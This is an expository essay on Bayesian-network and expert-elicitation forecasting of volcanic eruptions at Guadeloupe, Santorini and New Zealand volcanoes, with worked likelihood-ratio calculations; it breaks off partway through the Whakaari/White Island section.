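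The observatory normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month near the volcano. It recorded 30 in a few days in July 1975, nearly 300 late that year, and more than 600 a month by the following spring. On 8 July 1976 the volcano exploded without warning, and 25,000 people fled before anyone ordered them to. Dorel and Feuillard (1980), in *Note sur la crise sismo-volcanique à la Soufrière de La Guadeloupe 1975-1977*, counted 16,467 earthquakes over 21 months, 153 of them clearly felt.

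The base rate depended on which past eruptions one counted. *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983) cites a count of 16 historical eruptions in the same island chain, all at volcanoes where geologists had found traces of recent pyroclastic flows. Five of the 16 (31%) had produced such flows, at least two of them within two days of starting. La Soufrière's own five eruptions between 1690 and 1956 had produced none, but five is a small sample. If one eruption in five turned magmatic, a run of five without one would still happen a third of the time.

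*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a timeline of what the scientists told officials. In July Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris research institute, said that no magma was involved and that a deadly flow was extremely unlikely. Others disagreed. On 10 August John Tomblin, who headed a seismic research unit in Trinidad, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, which makes a 12.5% chance of both. Two days later some of the scientists reported that 40% of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass. New magma forms glass when it cools quickly, so they took this as a sign that magma was close to the surface.

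On 15 August Tomblin and the head of the local observatory joined Robert Brousse, who led the government's scientific committee, in telling officials that the process was irreversible. The prefect, the French state's chief official on the island, ordered an evacuation, and by that evening about 73,600 people had left. The next day Brousse put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Tazieff returned at the end of the month and contradicted him. In October Tazieff's institute removed him as head of its observatories.

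Steam explosions continued until 1 March 1977, 26 in all, but no magmatic eruption followed and nobody died. In November 1976 an international committee endorsed the August evacuation but judged that the direct risk was now low, and the evacuation formally ended on 15 December. It had cost about $342 million at 1976 values. In *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) report that some people still see the evacuation as unnecessary and that the crisis left a distrust of science on the island.

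### Asking for each probability twice

In November 2007 seven volcanologists, including the study's authors, met in Bristol for two days to build a Bayesian network of the crisis. The network has five hidden variables, and the most important are whether magma is entering the chamber 5 km or more below the surface (called deep unrest here) and whether magma is rising from it. Ten other variables are signs that people could observe in 1976. The last variable is the outcome over the next three months, which can be no eruption, a phreatic eruption, a magmatic eruption or a magmatic eruption with a sideways blast.

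The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 62 probabilities. They estimated the probability of most signs twice, first supposing that the hidden state was absent and then that it was present. For example, they estimated the chance of identifying fresh glass in the ash if magma was not ascending, and the chance if it was. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the likelihood ratio.

The organisers weighted the experts equally, without the performance weights used on Montserrat, because the group was small and its specialisms varied. Willy Aspinall, who ran the elicitation, also tried weights based on his own view of each expert's experience, with the highest about 4.5 times the lowest, but the pooled answers hardly changed.

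### From earthquakes to an eruption

The ratios in the table use the pooled medians from the elicitation tables, *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis*. The last column gives the average share of the uncertainty about the outcome that each sign removes. Those figures come from another supplement to the study, *Mutual Information percentage (MI%) calculated for eruption node*.

| Sign | Hidden state | Probability if present | Probability if absent | Likelihood ratio | Uncertainty removed |
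|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rate of felt earthquakes | Deep unrest | 0.50 | 0.00042 | 1,190 | 10.4% |
| High rate of recorded earthquakes | Deep unrest | 0.56 | 0.0096 | 58 | 11.5% |
| Continuous tremor | Groundwater disturbed by ascending magma | 0.83 | 0.031 | 27 | 7.9% |
| Stronger, acid-rich steam vents | Groundwater disturbed by deep magma | 0.68 | 0.035 | 19 | 5.5% |
| High tilt, established survey method | Deep deformation | 0.64 | 0.081 | 7.9 | 2.4% |
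| Fresh glass | Magma ascent | 0.79 | 0.16 | 4.9 | 5.5% |
| Sulphur dioxide | Magma ascent | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.2% |
| High tilt, borehole-type instrument | Deep deformation | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.0% |

A high rate of recorded earthquakes means more than 120 a month. The pooled prior for deep unrest was 0.08, or odds of 0.087. Multiplying those odds by the sign's likelihood ratio of 58 gives about 5.1, so this one sign raises the probability of deep unrest from 8% to 84%.

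The experts thought magma usually stays at depth. They gave it a 10% chance of ascending within three months of deep unrest, so the chance of ascent after the earthquake reading is about 8%. A report of sulphur dioxide alone would raise this to 11%, and a report of fresh glass alone would raise it to 31%. Both reports together would raise it to 38% if they were conditionally independent.

Ascending magma may still fail to erupt. If both the ascending magma and the deep magma have disturbed the groundwater, the pooled medians give 0.27 for a magmatic eruption and a further 0.20 for one with a blast. The earthquakes and the glass together imply a 31% chance of ascending magma, so the chance of either kind of eruption is 0.31 × 0.47, or about 15%. Without the glass report it would be about 4%. A sign with a ratio of 58 for deep unrest still leaves a magmatic eruption fairly unlikely, because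 magma can stall at two later stages.

The last column of the table takes those stages into account. It is the mutual information between a sign and the outcome, as a percentage:

uncertainty removed = 100 × [H(outcome) − H(outcome | sign)] / H(outcome)

H is the entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Frequent shallow earthquakes, less than 5 km down, removed 13.1% of the uncertainty, more than any other observable sign. Knowing whether magma was ascending would have removed only 19%. Even perfect instruments would therefore have left most of the uncertainty, at least on these experts' understanding of the volcano.

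Shallow earthquakes are missing from the table because they have no single likelihood ratio. The experts gave them a probability of 0.019 if nothing has disturbed the groundwater and 0.92 if magma ascends and disturbs it, a ratio of about 48. But deep magma can also cause shallow earthquakes without ascending, by heating the groundwater. In that case their probability is already 0.46, and ascent raises it to 0.97, a ratio of about 2, so the earthquakes are much weaker evidence of ascent.

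### The same earthquakes counted three times

The earthquake variables, which have high ratios, also overlap. Felt earthquakes are normally recorded too, and a third variable, total seismicity, combines the recorded and felt counts and has a ratio of about 580. The experts estimated each of the three given only whether deep unrest was present, so the network treats them as conditionally independent. Multiplying just the ratios for recorded and felt earthquakes raises the probability of deep unrest from 8% to 99.98%, which is far too high for two counts of the same earthquakes.

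The mistake raises the probability of deep unrest from 84% to near certainty, but it raises the chance of ascent only from about 8% to 10%, because earthquakes counted this way can affect the forecast only through deep unrest. A panel that applied the three ratios directly to the chance of an eruption would have got an alarmingly high probability.

### How wide the answers were

The worked update uses one number for each probability, but the experts' ranges were very wide. The pooled 90% range for the prior probability of deep unrest ran from 0.0076% to 81%. With the same ratio of 58, the earthquake reading would raise the low end to 0.4% and the high end to 99.6%.

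The ratio was just as uncertain. The experts' range for the probability of a high earthquake rate went as low as 0.082 if there was deep unrest and as high as 0.12 if there was none. Those two figures give a ratio of 0.7, which would make the earthquakes slight evidence against deep unrest. Hardly anyone would hold both extremes at once, but they show how uncertain the group felt.

Hincks and colleagues compared the prior of 0.08, which implies one intrusion of magma every 3.1 years, with the historical record. They counted six possible intrusions between 1956 and 1975, a similar rate of about one every 3.3 years. However, they identified these intrusions from bursts of earthquakes, so the comparison assumes that magma causes such bursts, which is part of what the network is meant to estimate.

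To carry the uncertainty through to the forecast, the study fitted a distribution to each pooled answer and ran the network 10,000 times with values drawn at random from those distributions. For 31 August 1976, the probability of no eruption had a mean of 48% and a 90% range from 7% to 89%. The probability of a magmatic eruption without a blast had a mean of 20%, a median of 13% and a range from 0.4% to 65%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of the runs gave much higher probabilities than the rest.

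### The forecast over time

A third supplement, *Marginal distributions for probability of eruption*, gives the network's mean probabilities for the following three months. The table shows them rounded, with the two magmatic outcomes added together.

| Date | No eruption | Phreatic eruption | Magmatic eruption or blast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 1975 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 9 July 1976 | 58% | 12% | 30% |
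| 13 August 1976 | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| 29 August 1976 | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| 31 August 1976 | 48% | 12% | 41% |
| 30 November 1976 | 89% | 7% | 4% |
| 1 March 1977 | 84% | 7% | 9% |

The supplement has no figure between July 1975 and the day after the first explosion, so it can't show whether the earthquakes of spring 1976 would have led the network to give a useful warning before 8 July.

Once the crisis was under way, the forecast hardly responded to the earthquakes. They averaged 609 a month over the three months before 9 July, 1,194 before 13 August and 2,473 before 29 August. All three rates fall into the network's "high" category, so they had the same effect on the forecast. The forecast peaked on 31 August, after the scientists had reported fresh glass and when all the other signs were present or elevated.

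The network did badly at forecasting steam explosions. On 31 August it gave a phreatic eruption a 12% chance, and nine explosions followed in the next three months. On every date in the table from 9 July to 30 November, it gave a phreatic eruption a chance of 12% or less, and each time one followed. Hincks and colleagues explain that they did not include explosions among the inputs, so one explosion did not raise the forecast probability of another. They acknowledge that adding this link would improve the network. The network was less wrong about a magmatic eruption, which officials cared about most, but its "no eruption" figures were not successful forecasts.

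### When the reading itself is wrong

The glass in the ash was probably not new. Hincks and colleagues say that the steam explosions had dug it up in pumice from the eruption of around 1530, or that the scientists may even have mistaken clay minerals for glass. On 31 August the reported share of glass from new magma reached 85%, but on 19 September Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States reported no fresh glass in ash from the July explosion.

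The experts in 2007 allowed for this kind of error by putting the chance of a fresh-glass report when no magma is ascending at 0.16, which keeps the ratio down to 4.9. If that chance had been 1%, the ratio would have been 79, and the report would have raised the probability of ascent from 8% to 88%. Anyone who took the glass as near-proof of rising magma in 1976 was in effect assuming that the laboratory almost never made this mistake.

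When the table of probabilities already allows for misidentification, an analyst shouldn't discount the reading again. The weighted average described earlier for a doubtful instrument suits likelihoods that assume a genuine signal. The likelihoods here are for a report of glass, which may be false, so applying both corrections would give the glass too little weight.

The laboratory's report on fresh glass could have had a large effect on an official's decision. If we treat Tomblin's "magma present" as roughly the same as magma ascending, applying the 2007 ratio for glass to his estimate of 10 August raises the probability of magma from 25% to 62% and that of a large eruption from 12.5% to 31%. If the laboratory had looked for fresh glass and reported none, the figures would have been 8% and 4%. Tomblin's 12.5% was just above the 10% evacuation threshold that Marzocchi and Woo suggest for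 Vesuvius, so one microscope result could have put the estimate well above or well below that threshold.

Scientists can also miss real warning signs. Mount St Helens in the United States threw out glassy fragments of new magma before its 1980 eruption, but they lacked the usual bubbles, and scientists recognised them only afterwards. At Merapi in Indonesia in 2010, early ash contained material that could have warned of what followed, but scientists did not analyse it until months later.

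The gas evidence was weaker still. Brousse said on 16 August that magmatic gases were present, but a report on 21 September found no evidence of new magmatic gas. Nobody published sulphur dioxide measurements from the crisis. Gas samples reacted inside their containers. Tropical rain and groundwater could wash out sulphur dioxide before it reached an instrument, and hydrogen sulphide, another volcanic gas, could turn into sulphur dioxide in the air.

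Four of the seven experts put the chance of detecting sulphur dioxide when magma was not ascending at 0.5, with no range. They may have meant that they had no idea, but the network used 0.5 as a real false-alarm rate and divided their estimate for ascending magma by it. Experts who consider a sign uninformative have to give it the same probability in both cases, whatever that probability is.

### A median that nobody held

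The tiltmeters from Los Alamos were designed for boreholes, but the scientists set them up at the surface, where wind, rain and unstable ground could disturb them. When asked how likely a high reading was if there was deep deformation, three experts gave medians of about 0.9 or more, three gave about 0.7 or less, and one did not answer. The pooled median was 0.82, between the two groups, and Aspinall noted beside it that it "doesn't reflect anyone's view".

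The experts disagreed about how noisy the instrument was, but here that hardly mattered because they agreed that its readings were weak evidence. Those who expected high readings with deep deformation also expected them without it, so each expert's pair of answers gives a likelihood ratio between about 1 and 1.7.

A similar split over shallow earthquakes was more serious, because they were the most informative sign. Four experts thought them quite likely if deep magma had disturbed the groundwater but was not ascending, and three thought them much less likely. The pooled median of 0.46 hides this disagreement. With the pooled 0.97 for ascending magma, an answer of 0.7 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which makes the earthquakes almost no evidence of ascent, while an answer of 0.1 gives a ratio of nearly 10, which makes them strong evidence.

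Hincks and colleagues say that ideally the experts would have discussed such differences and then answered again, as the Montserrat group later did. The Bristol meeting left the differences unresolved, and Hincks and colleagues call the elicitation "rather perfunctory".

### Experts who knew how it ended

Everyone at the meeting knew that no magmatic eruption had followed. Aspinall had helped to monitor the volcano in 1976, and another author, Jean-Christophe Komorowski, had later directed the Guadeloupe observatory. The organisers limited the network to signs available at the time. They also entered the glass as scientists had reported it, despite knowing that the report was wrong. These were the right choices for judging a decision made in 1976.

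They could not do the same for the likelihoods, because the group found it impossible to put themselves back into the thinking of the 1970s. The experts knew about a famous false report of glass when they gave 0.16 for a false report, and a panel in August 1976 might have given a much lower figure. Aspinall said their ranges for glass were wider than those of "the 'expert' in 1976". The experts also discussed a 1979 analysis showing earthquakes moving upwards during the crisis, which may have influenced their answers about shallow earthquakes.

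Hindsight may have made the forecasts too high or too low. Knowing the outcome would tend to lower the probability of an eruption, while later research suggesting that magma was involved would tend to raise it. Feuillard and colleagues interpreted the crisis as a magmatic eruption that failed to reach the surface, and Boichu (2011) attributes chlorine in the volcano's hot springs over the next 15 years to repeated injections of magmatic gas. A rival explanation is that minerals sealed the groundwater system until pressure built up, without any change in the magma. Nobody can therefore score the network's estimate of whether magma had moved, even now. Hincks and colleagues think some of their eruption probabilities may be too high, particularly for a blast, to which the network gave the same probability as a magmatic eruption without one.

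### Was the evacuation a mistake?

Hincks and colleagues argue that the decision to evacuate should be judged by the evidence officials had. For 31 August, the network gave about a 50% chance of no eruption and about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption or blast, so it did not clearly favour either. They conclude that the evacuation was rational and defensible, and that the very definite views some scientists expressed were hard to justify. The islanders who call the evacuation unnecessary are judging it by what followed. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes: Eruption Roulette* (1996) did the same to some extent when it presented Guadeloupe among warnings that had not "panned out".

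Their argument is sound, but the 40% is for a date two weeks after the evacuation. The nearest earlier figure is 25%, for 13 August. It may be slightly too low given the evidence available that day, because the timeline dates the first report of glass to 12 August, while the authors link the glass to the peak at the end of the month. A 25% chance is still well above the 10% threshold for Vesuvius, although an evacuation that lasted longer or saved fewer lives than Marzocchi and Woo assumed would need a higher threshold.

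For most of the forecasts, the outcome is only weak evidence about who was right. If the true chance of a magmatic eruption was 25%, three evacuations in four would end without one. If Tazieff's "extremely unlikely" meant 1%, the quiet ending had a 99% chance on his view and a 75% chance on the network's, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in his favour. If the prefect meant no major eruption when he gave "nothing" a 1 in 10,000 chance, the ending was thousands of times more likely on either of the other two views than on his.

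The case for keeping people away until December is less clear. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* weighs lives saved against disruption for a delayed return home, as it does for the evacuation itself. Recorded earthquakes fell from 5,989 in August to 1,716 in September, then rose to 2,315 in October. Over the autumn, the reports of fresh glass and magmatic gas both lost their support. The study put the probability of a magmatic eruption or blast at 41% on 31 August and 4% on 30 November, but calculated no probabilities in between. At some point in those three months, it may have fallen below a reasonable threshold for keeping tens of thousands of people from their homes.

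## Santorini 2011–2012: a network updated month by month

The volcanologists who built the Guadeloupe network in 2007 had known for three decades how that crisis ended. Willy Aspinall, who ran their elicitation, built another network in January 2012, during volcanic unrest on the Greek island of Santorini, before anyone knew what would follow. He and Gordon Woo also designed a version that could be updated with new readings each period. The unrest died down before they could develop it fully, so their published examples of this updating use hypothetical readings.

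### Why the British government wanted probabilities

Santorini surrounds a caldera, a large basin left by the collapse of a volcano. Its last catastrophic eruption was about 3,600 years ago. Recent eruptions have been far milder, mostly lava and small ash explosions on islets in the middle of the caldera. The last was in 1950. In January 2011 earthquakes beneath the islets became more frequent and the ground began to swell. By March 2012 part of the islets had risen by up to 15 cm, according to Segou, Dervisi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Seismicity Monitoring in the Rapid Scientific Response to the 2025 Santorini Crisis*.

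Santorini has about 15,000 permanent residents and receives millions of tourists a year. Aspinall and Woo (2014) explain in *Santorini unrest 2011–2012* that several governments feared for their nationals there. Evacuating a small island with little transport would have been hard, especially if ash had closed the airfield. The UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser therefore sought urgent advice through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies.

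The signs were ambiguous because tectonic stress can also cause earthquakes and lift the ground. Aspinall and Woo warn that volcanologists in a crisis tend to overlook this possibility. Aspinall and Woo thought it could be more dangerous than volcanic unrest, since a strong local earthquake might kill or injure hundreds of people, while an eruption would probably cause several casualties. A separate assessment for the UK government covered the earthquake risk.

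### Four indicators at one moment

The first network has one outcome variable with four possible values for 2012: no magmatic activity, a failed intrusion (magma moves but does not erupt), an eruption starting with lava, and an eruption starting with an explosion. Four indicators depend on it:

- ordinary earthquakes, caused by breaking rock;
- long-period earthquakes or tremor, which usually mean that fluid or gas is moving underground;
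- inflation of the ground;
- gas with a magmatic signature.

Aspinall and Woo took their base rate from the gaps between eruptions since the 1570s, which averaged about 70 years. That implies 1.4% a year, which they rounded up to about 2%. A different statistical curve, which accounted for the 62 years since the last eruption, gave only 0.6%. They kept the higher figure for caution and divided it among the three magmatic outcomes, assigning 1.5% to an eruption.

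Aspinall chose all the probabilities himself, "in extreme haste over a few hours". The four indicators need 24 conditional probabilities, and no panel checked them. The table gives the network's results for two extreme sets of readings.

| Outcome in 2012 | No readings entered | All four signs quiet | All four signs positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No magmatic activity | 98% | 99.98% | 0.19% |
| Failed intrusion | 0.5% | 0.012% | 15.9% |
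| Lava eruption | 1.4% | 0.0055% | 76.6% |
| Explosive eruption | 0.1% | 0.00003% | 7.3% |

With all four signs positive, the probability of an eruption rises from 1.5% to 84%. The readings have a combined likelihood ratio of about 26,000 for magmatic activity of any kind, but only about 340 for an eruption, because a failed intrusion produces much the same signs.

The table does not include the combination of signs that scientists saw on Santorini in early 2012, and Aspinall and Woo give no probability for it in their discussion, but their published values allow a rough calculation. In the network, before any readings, frequent ordinary earthquakes have a 21.5% chance and inflation has a 17% chance. Magma is active in only 2% of years, so most of these signs must come from years without it. Even if both signs always accompanied active magma, they would still appear in about 20% and 15% of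 the other years. Their likelihood ratios for magma are therefore at most about 5 and 6.5, and the two signs together can raise its probability from 2% to no more than about 40%.

Long-period earthquakes and magmatic gas are much rarer in the network, at about 3% each, so observing either one raises the probability of magma far more. The result for all four signs implies that adding long-period earthquakes to the other two signs would raise that probability to at least 85%, even with no gas reading. Segou and colleagues note that researchers later reported long-period earthquakes under Santorini during the 2011–2012 unrest. The forecast would have been very different if an analyst had entered them in January 2012.

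### Which assumptions matter

Choosing the cautious base rate hardly affects the most alarming forecast, because the evidence for magma is so strong in that case. If we cut all three magmatic priors to a third of their values and keep the likelihoods the same, the probability of an eruption when all four signs are positive is still 84%. The base rate matters more when the evidence is weak. With only ordinary earthquakes and inflation, the upper limit for magma would fall from 40% to about 18%.

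The result depends most on how often magma is assumed to erupt once it starts to move. Aspinall and Woo assumed that an eruption was three times as likely as a failed intrusion, but admitted that they had no basis for estimating failed intrusions at Santorini. If that ratio were reversed, the same four positive signs would give an eruption a probability of only 37%. The four indicators do little to correct a mistake in the ratio, because they mainly show whether magma is active.

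Later evidence suggests that the original ratio was too high. Segou and colleagues cite a study that interpreted the 2011–2012 unrest as two pulses of magma entering a reservoir about 4 km down, with no eruption. This is only one recent case, but before modern instruments, magma that rose without erupting may have left no record, while eruptions did. A history made up mostly of eruptions makes magma look more likely to erupt than it is.

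### One period's posterior as the next period's prior

The second network has a copy of the outcome variable for each period, with four indicators under each copy. After the first assessment, the indicators record trends or changes of trend. Aspinall and Woo did not fix the length of a period but suggested days, weeks or months. They describe the design as a compromise between a single-date network and a full dynamic network, which would model how the volcano's present state depends on its past states.

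The first network's figures can illustrate the basic monthly update. Suppose all four signs are positive in January and quiet in February. January's posterior becomes February's prior. Dividing each figure in the "quiet" column of the earlier table by the original prior for that outcome shows how much a quiet reading favours it. Multiplying these ratios by February's prior, then scaling the products to add up to 100%, gives February's posterior.

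| Outcome | February's prior | Multiplier for quiet signs | Product | February's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No magmatic activity | 0.19% | 1.02 | 0.194 | 22% |
| Failed intrusion | 15.9% | 0.024 | 0.382 | 43% |
| Lava eruption | 76.6% | 0.0039 | 0.301 | 34% |
| Explosive eruption | 7.3% | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The probability of an eruption falls from 84% to just over a third, and a failed intrusion becomes the most likely outcome. January's readings were much stronger evidence for magma than February's are against it, so February's only partly offset them. An analyst who restarted from the original 2% each month would have ignored January's readings and put the chance of an eruption in February at about 1 in 18,000.

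If all four signs stay positive in February, the same arithmetic raises the probability of an eruption from 84% to 90%. But that counts the same evidence twice if February's earthquakes merely continue January's. More frequent updates make the problem worse, because yesterday's earthquake rate largely predicts today's.

This simple calculation also ignores the order of events. A quiet January followed by an alarming February would give the same result as the reverse, although a volcano that has just become restless differs from one that has just calmed down. Recording trends can help, but someone then has to estimate how likely each trend is under each outcome, which Aspinall and Woo call a major task.

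The forecast should also fall as time passes without an eruption, because the outcome variable refers to a fixed year. If an eruption is equally likely to occur in any month of that year, six months without one would reduce the forecast from 84% to 72%, even if the indicators had not changed.

Later readings can also change the network's probabilities for earlier periods. A quiet February makes it less likely that in January the volcano was heading for an eruption. This is useful for understanding the volcano, but scoring the forecasts requires the January probability as it stood in January.

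### When a reading is missing

If an instrument fails, the analyst can leave its indicator blank. The network then uses the remaining indicators, and it can also estimate what the missing instrument would probably have shown. With all four indicators blank, the probability of an eruption stays at 1.5%, but with all four quiet it drops to about 0.006%. Recording a failed instrument as "no signal" would therefore be dangerous, because it would make an eruption look less likely than the evidence supports.

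The gas indicator has a third value, "uncertain", which is also different from leaving it blank. "Uncertain" has its own probability under each outcome, so entering it can change the forecast. In the all-quiet example, Aspinall and Woo set gas to "uncertain" rather than "hydrothermal", the reading expected from heated groundwater.

Leaving a failed instrument's reading blank is safe only if the failure has nothing to do with the volcano. If strong earthquakes or ash disable instruments, the failure is a sign of unrest, and the network needs a variable for it.

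### What more indicators would add

The third network has 15 variables. It allows for different ways of measuring the same thing, such as satellite positioning and satellite radar for ground movement. It adds indirect signs, such as warmer or bubbling sea water, which may mean that gas is escaping from the seabed. It also includes the number of earthquakes people felt, so that analysts can use accounts of eruptions that predate modern instruments.

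These additions would make the network more robust when an instrument fails, and they link it to a longer historical record. Aspinall and Woo do not test whether the additions improve the forecast. Two instruments that measure the same swelling mostly help to show that the swelling is real. They provide much weaker evidence about whether magma caused it or whether the magma will erupt. Each extra variable also requires more conditional probabilities, and Aspinall had only hours to choose those for the first network.

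Aspinall and Woo conclude that people can't reliably weigh even three or four indicators in their heads. The calculations support this, because few people would guess that four positive signs make magma nearly certain but leave a 16% chance of no eruption, or that the chance of an eruption would still be about one in three if a completely quiet month followed.

Their paper does not compare the network with unaided experts, though, so it can't show that the network's forecasts are more accurate. On Montserrat, one group of experts gave almost identical answers through a network and when asked directly. The Santorini network's inputs also depend on judgment, and the most important one, how often magma erupts, was a guess. The network's main advantage is that a critic can find that guess, change it and see the forecast drop from 84% to 37%. Aspinall and Woo advise against basing operational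 decisions on the network's figures alone, and recommend that a wider group of experts build and check such a network before a crisis begins.

Santorini did not erupt in 2012, but that is little evidence for or against the network. There is no published forecast for the readings scientists actually had, so the network's accuracy can't be scored against the outcome. The lack of an eruption is consistent with both a failed intrusion and unrest that never involved magma.

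Woo (2017), in *Stochastic Modelling of Past Volcanic Crises*, observes that people tend to lose interest in estimating how close a volcano came to erupting once the crisis is over. He considers this a mistake, because understanding past unrest better would improve the next forecast. At that time, continuously tracking the probability of an eruption was still an aspiration.

### The 2025 earthquakes

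In late January 2025, earthquakes became more frequent under the sea between Santorini and the neighbouring island of Amorgos. Five exceeded magnitude 5 in the first two weeks of February. Greek civil protection authorities declared a state of emergency from 6 February to 3 March, and some people left Santorini without being officially ordered to.

Segou and colleagues analysed the recordings daily with machine-learning software, which detected 40,224 earthquakes between 1 February and 3 March, compared with 3,733 in the standard catalogue. They passed their results to Costas Synolakis of the Academy of Athens, who sat on a national committee on the unrest.

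The group used several of the same kinds of indicator as the 2012 network, but stated its conclusions in words. The earthquakes came in bursts, which are common when fluids move underground and unusual in purely tectonic sequences. Some of the larger earthquakes also broke the rock in ways similar to those seen in magma intrusions elsewhere. The group concluded from these signs that magma was probably involved. It found only 61 possible long-period earthquakes in February and no shallow tremor, which supported its view that an eruption was not imminent.

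The group also compared the crisis with seven episodes at other volcanoes, and identified only one, at Dofen in Ethiopia, as an intrusion without an eruption. It had chosen the seven because they resembled the Santorini earthquakes, not as a representative sample of intrusions, and none was at the more explosive kind of volcano found near Santorini. This makes them an unreliable base rate, and using them as one would make an eruption look very likely.

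The public statements also expressed likelihood in words, not numbers. On 16 February two official scientific committees attributed the activity to a combination of tectonic processes and deeper magma (Proto Thema, 2025). On 21 March they said that activity remained low but that they could not exclude occasional stronger earthquakes (ANA-MPA, *Committees convene on seismic activity in the sea area between Santorini and Amorgos*, 2025). Efthimios Lekkas, who headed the state earthquake planning organisation, told the public that a magnitude 6 earthquake had a "low probability" (Proto Thema). Synolakis thought that the activity might fade, a major earthquake might strike, or there might be a small eruption (The Greek Herald, *Experts ‘cannot rule out volcanic eruption’ as earthquakes continue to hit Santorini*). Residents could not tell from such statements whether the chance of an eruption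 was 1% or 20%.

No record has turned up that anyone used a Bayesian network during the 2025 crisis or published an eruption probability updated from the monitoring data. The committees may still have made such estimates and kept them private.

Kolumbo, an underwater volcano northeast of Santorini, was close to the 2025 earthquakes. *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece*, by Bevilacqua, de’ Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, describes an elicitation in which 15 specialists answered 64 questions about the volcano. The questions were organised as an event tree, and the answers were pooled with the Classical Model. The workshops took place in May and October 2023, more than a year before the crisis, according to the supplement *Questionnaires adopted in the Kolumbo elicitation*. The pooled answers could have served as priors, but updating them would still have required likelihoods for the 2025 readings.

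Eruption probabilities based on the historical record differ widely. To Vima reports that a researcher named Papadopoulos used a revised list of past eruptions to estimate a 13% chance of an eruption within five years and roughly 25% within ten. The statistical curve that Aspinall and Woo set aside in 2012 gave about 3% for five years.

The basic network from 2012 records long-period earthquakes and tremor only as present or absent, so in 2025 even a few deep long-period earthquakes would have counted as "present" and raised the probability of an eruption. Segou and colleagues treated these earthquakes as evidence of magma at depth, and the absence of shallow tremor as a reason to think that an eruption was not close. A network would need separate indicators for deep long-period earthquakes and shallow tremor, and a hidden variable for how far the magma had risen.

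The cause of the earthquakes may also have changed during the crisis. Segou and colleagues thought that magma was driving them until about 12 February and that ordinary faults may have taken over afterwards. *2025 Santorini-Amorgos crisis triggered by a transition from volcanic to regular tectonic activity* (2025) dates the intrusion to 27–31 January. A year later, To Vima reported that scientists still disagreed about whether magma had caused the ground movement on Santorini. Carrying January's posterior into February unchanged would have meant assuming that the cause stayed the same, so the network's designers would also have needed to estimate the chance that it had changed.

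## New Zealand: routine estimates checked against models and eruptions

The updating network for Santorini was never run during a real crisis. A group of volcanologists at GNS Science, New Zealand's national geological agency, has given new eruption probabilities on a fixed schedule since 2014, in quiet periods as well as alarming ones. The group also sets the official alert level for each volcano.

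The schedule exists mainly to protect the scientists. In November 2012 the Te Maari vent on Tongariro volcano erupted without useful warning, a few minutes after several GNS Science staff had been there. An investigation recommended that the agency calculate the risk before sending people onto a restless volcano.

### The regular question

*Automated Eruption Forecasting at Frequently Active Volcanoes Using Bayesian Networks* (Christophersen and colleagues, 2022) describes the routine at Ruapehu, a volcano with a warm crater lake and three ski areas on its slopes. Each member of the group gives a best guess, a minimum and a maximum for the probability that an eruption will affect ground beyond the crater rim within a set number of days.

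The number of days depends on the Volcanic Alert Level, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 1 (minor unrest), the group forecasts the next 91 days and repeats the forecast every 13 weeks. At level 2 (moderate to heightened unrest), it forecasts the next 28 days and repeats the forecast every four weeks. It also forecasts more often after an eruption. A jump in a single instrument's readings leads to a new round only if the group decides to change the alert level.

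At least eight people must take part, including a geochemist, a geophysicist and a geologist. They email their answers to a moderator, the only person who knows who took part. This makes it harder for a senior colleague to sway the others, although they have all discussed the same data in meetings. When Christophersen and colleagues quote the group's result, they usually give the 84th percentile, which is well above the middle of the group's range. This suits a safety calculation but overstates what the group considers most likely.

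### From a probability to permission to visit

GNS Science uses the result to calculate the risk to its staff. It spreads the eruption probability evenly over the hours in the window, then multiplies the hourly figure by the chance that an eruption would kill someone at a given distance from the vent, mainly through flying rocks or pyroclastic flows.

*Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting* (Christophersen, Deligne and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff need approval from different levels of management when the hourly risk of death passes 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Suppose an eruption would kill half the people at a sampling site. If the group gives a 9% chance of an eruption in 91 days, the hourly risk of death at the site is about 1 in 46,000. If it gives a 30% chance in 28 days, the risk rises to about 1 in 3,800, which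 passes the 1 in 10,000 threshold.

An eruption probability that is ten times too high therefore means a visit needs approval from about one level higher, and might stop scientists from collecting data they need to interpret the unrest. If the probability is ten times too low, scientists could face a risk their managers did not knowingly accept.

### 120 probabilities for Whakaari

The group found such small probabilities hard to estimate and had no shared model. Christophersen, Deligne and colleagues therefore tried a Bayesian network for Whakaari/White Island, an active volcano about 50 km off the North Island and, at the time, a major tourist attraction. They adapted the network that Hincks and colleagues had built for Guadeloupe. The new network had 30 variables: four hidden processes, three kinds of eruption and 23 observable signs. In a workshop over two half-days, 11 experts estimated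 120 probabilities, each with an 80% range.

Every variable had only two values, so a "high" earthquake rate needed a threshold. The experts disliked fixed thresholds, pointing out that earthquakes before the deadly 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan had clearly increased but might still have fallen short of a warning level. The organisers let each expert choose a threshold. For a high rate of one type of earthquake, the choices included 5 a day and 100 a day. For elevated carbon dioxide, they ranged from 250 to 3,000 tonnes a day. Two experts could therefore have given the same probability for quite different earthquake rates or gas emissions.

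The experts agreed well on only 22 of the 120 questions. On another 43, one or two people differed from the rest. On 17, the group split in two, and on 38, the answers were spread very widely.

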